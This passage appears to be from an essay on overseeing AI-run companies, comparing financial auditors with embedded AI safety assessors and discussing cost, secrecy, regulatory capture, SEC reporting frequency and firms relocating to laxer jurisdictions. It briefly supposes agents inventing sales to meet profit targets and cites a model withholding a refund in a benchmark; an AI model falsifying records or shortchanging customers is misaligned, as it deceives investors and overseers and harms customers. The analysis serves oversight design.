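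Safety assessors mostly have to judge what an AI system might do in future, and nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough. Financial auditors can use 5% of profit as a starting point for materiality, but safety assessors have no equivalent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Auditors can also learn from past failures because false accounts often come to light eventually, whereas an assessor who wrongly calls a catastrophic risk low may get no useful feedback before the catastrophe happens.

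Assessors can be less financially dependent than auditors on the companies they examine. Pellworth pays its auditor, but Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

An automated firm needs both kinds of work. An auditor can establish whether the dairy received 40 pumps. An assessor could test whether Pellworth's agents would invent a sale if profit were about to fall below $20 million, by putting them in that situation and watching what they do. Neither result can replace the other, because an agent that behaves well in tests can still make mistakes, and accurate accounts this year do not show what the agents would do under pressure.

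### Cost, secrets and capture

Embedding six assessors in every listed company would be far too expensive. At $250,000 a year each, they would cost Pellworth $1.5 million a year, or 7.5% of its profit. Covering 4,000 companies would take 24,000 assessors and cost $6 billion a year. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. Regulators station examiners only at the largest banks, and could likewise place assessors only at the largest automated firms.

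They could also put assessors at the developers whose agents run many companies. If a thousand automated firms used the same model, one team could test how readily it invents entries. Testing the model would not be enough by itself, because a company's instructions also affect how the model behaves, as they probably did when Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a refund in Vending-Bench.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit inspection. Pellworth would lose customers if its rivals could read its agents' pricing rules, but an assessor or regulator can read them in confidence. Secrecy and inspection conflict more at AI developers, because details of how they train a model may be both their most valuable secret and the best evidence about the model's risks. Assessors can also carry secrets from one company to another, which is why Anthropic withholds its model architecture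 from them.

Boilerplate is the main weakness of public disclosure, and it could spread to the other requirements. Executives' certifications already use wording that the SEC prescribes, so an investor learns nothing new from the text itself. An assessor who visits every year might also start writing a standard report that neither side wants to argue about.

Regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over those meant to regulate them, is harder to guard against. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, who may hope to be invited back. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Companies can also help write the rules. Mowshowitz says Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

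Large companies may welcome an expensive rule, because it hurts smaller rivals more. Pellworth could afford a $1.5 million inspection, but a new pump maker with $2 million in profit could not. Lawmakers could exempt small companies. They could also let a regulator assign and pay the assessors, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors, though whoever controls the regulator's budget would still have some influence over the regulator.

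### The SEC wants companies to report less

US policy is moving away from detailed disclosure. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, arguing that this would save money and let managers concentrate on running the business. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, supported letting companies choose, and the SEC has since been moving toward allowing this. Atkins also hopes lighter requirements will persuade more companies to list their shares.

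That hope matters for automated firms because a private company in the United States usually does not have to publish its accounts. If strict rules would keep Pellworth private, outsiders would learn more from a shorter report that it was willing to file.

The argument about cost is weaker for a company run by AI. Pellworth's agents could prepare a quarterly report in hours, and its managers would have little other work for it to interrupt. A false sale in January would first appear in published figures around May with quarterly reports, or around August with half-yearly ones. But an auditor does only a limited review of quarterly reports, so the earlier figures would give outsiders a chance to spot the fraud but only limited assurance that there was none. Quarterly targets might also give agents more frequent reasons to invent sales.

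Companies might keep reporting quarterly even if the law stopped requiring it. Fewer than 10% of British companies stopped within about a year after the UK dropped its requirement in 2014, according to *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017). Investors can more easily put pressure on a company over a missing quarterly report than over a fact about its agents that they never knew existed.

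Atkins prefers general rules based on what matters to investors, and such a rule could in principle cover automation without mentioning AI. If a reasonable investor would want to know that agents run Pellworth, Pellworth may already have to say so. But Pellworth is the first to judge whether investors would want to know, and its agents may draft that judgement. In December 2025 a committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors recommended more specific guidance, under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it and explain any material effects it has on their operations. This would help investors compare companies, although Karasan's results suggest that companies would answer in generalities unless the SEC asked how they actually use AI.

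### Could they move somewhere laxer?

In Critch's production web, strict reporting rules fail because the companies take their business to countries with looser ones. This would be hard for Pellworth because it has a factory and a warehouse, and the SEC's rules would still apply to it as long as its shares traded in the US. It might be much easier for an automated company that sold software.

US rules already let such a company avoid some disclosure. A company based abroad can qualify as a "foreign private issuer", which does not have to file quarterly reports, although it still files audited accounts that its executives certify. If Americans own most of its shares, it qualifies only if most of its executives and most of its directors are neither US citizens nor residents, no more than half of its assets are in the United States, and it is run mainly from elsewhere. A company with 600 office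 staff in Ohio cannot easily pass these tests, but one with seven people could replace a few directors and move its software to a foreign subsidiary. It is also unclear where a company is run from when AI agents run it. In June 2025 the SEC asked whether it should tighten the definition, partly because many of these companies' shares now trade almost entirely in the United States.

Competition between states for companies has already weakened one kind of transparency. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to see internal records. After Tesla and several other companies left for other states, Delaware changed its law in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally demand only formal documents, such as board minutes, not emails. Delaware had other reasons for the change, including complaints about lawsuits, but the episode is close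 to what Critch predicted. At Pellworth, shareholders would learn very little from the minutes, because the board approves whatever the agents propose.

Strict rules can also attract companies, because investors pay more for shares they trust. *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) found that foreign companies with US listings were worth about 16% more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries. Better companies may have been more likely to list in the United States, which could explain part of the difference. An automated firm that investors found hard to understand might gain more than most from accepting strict inspection, if it had nothing to hide.

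A company with something to hide would be the most likely to leave. Governments can make leaving less useful by tying the rules to a company's customers, banks and investors instead of its legal home. If American banks could open accounts only for agents with a registered owner, a company that moved abroad would still have to name an owner before an American dairy could pay it for pumps.
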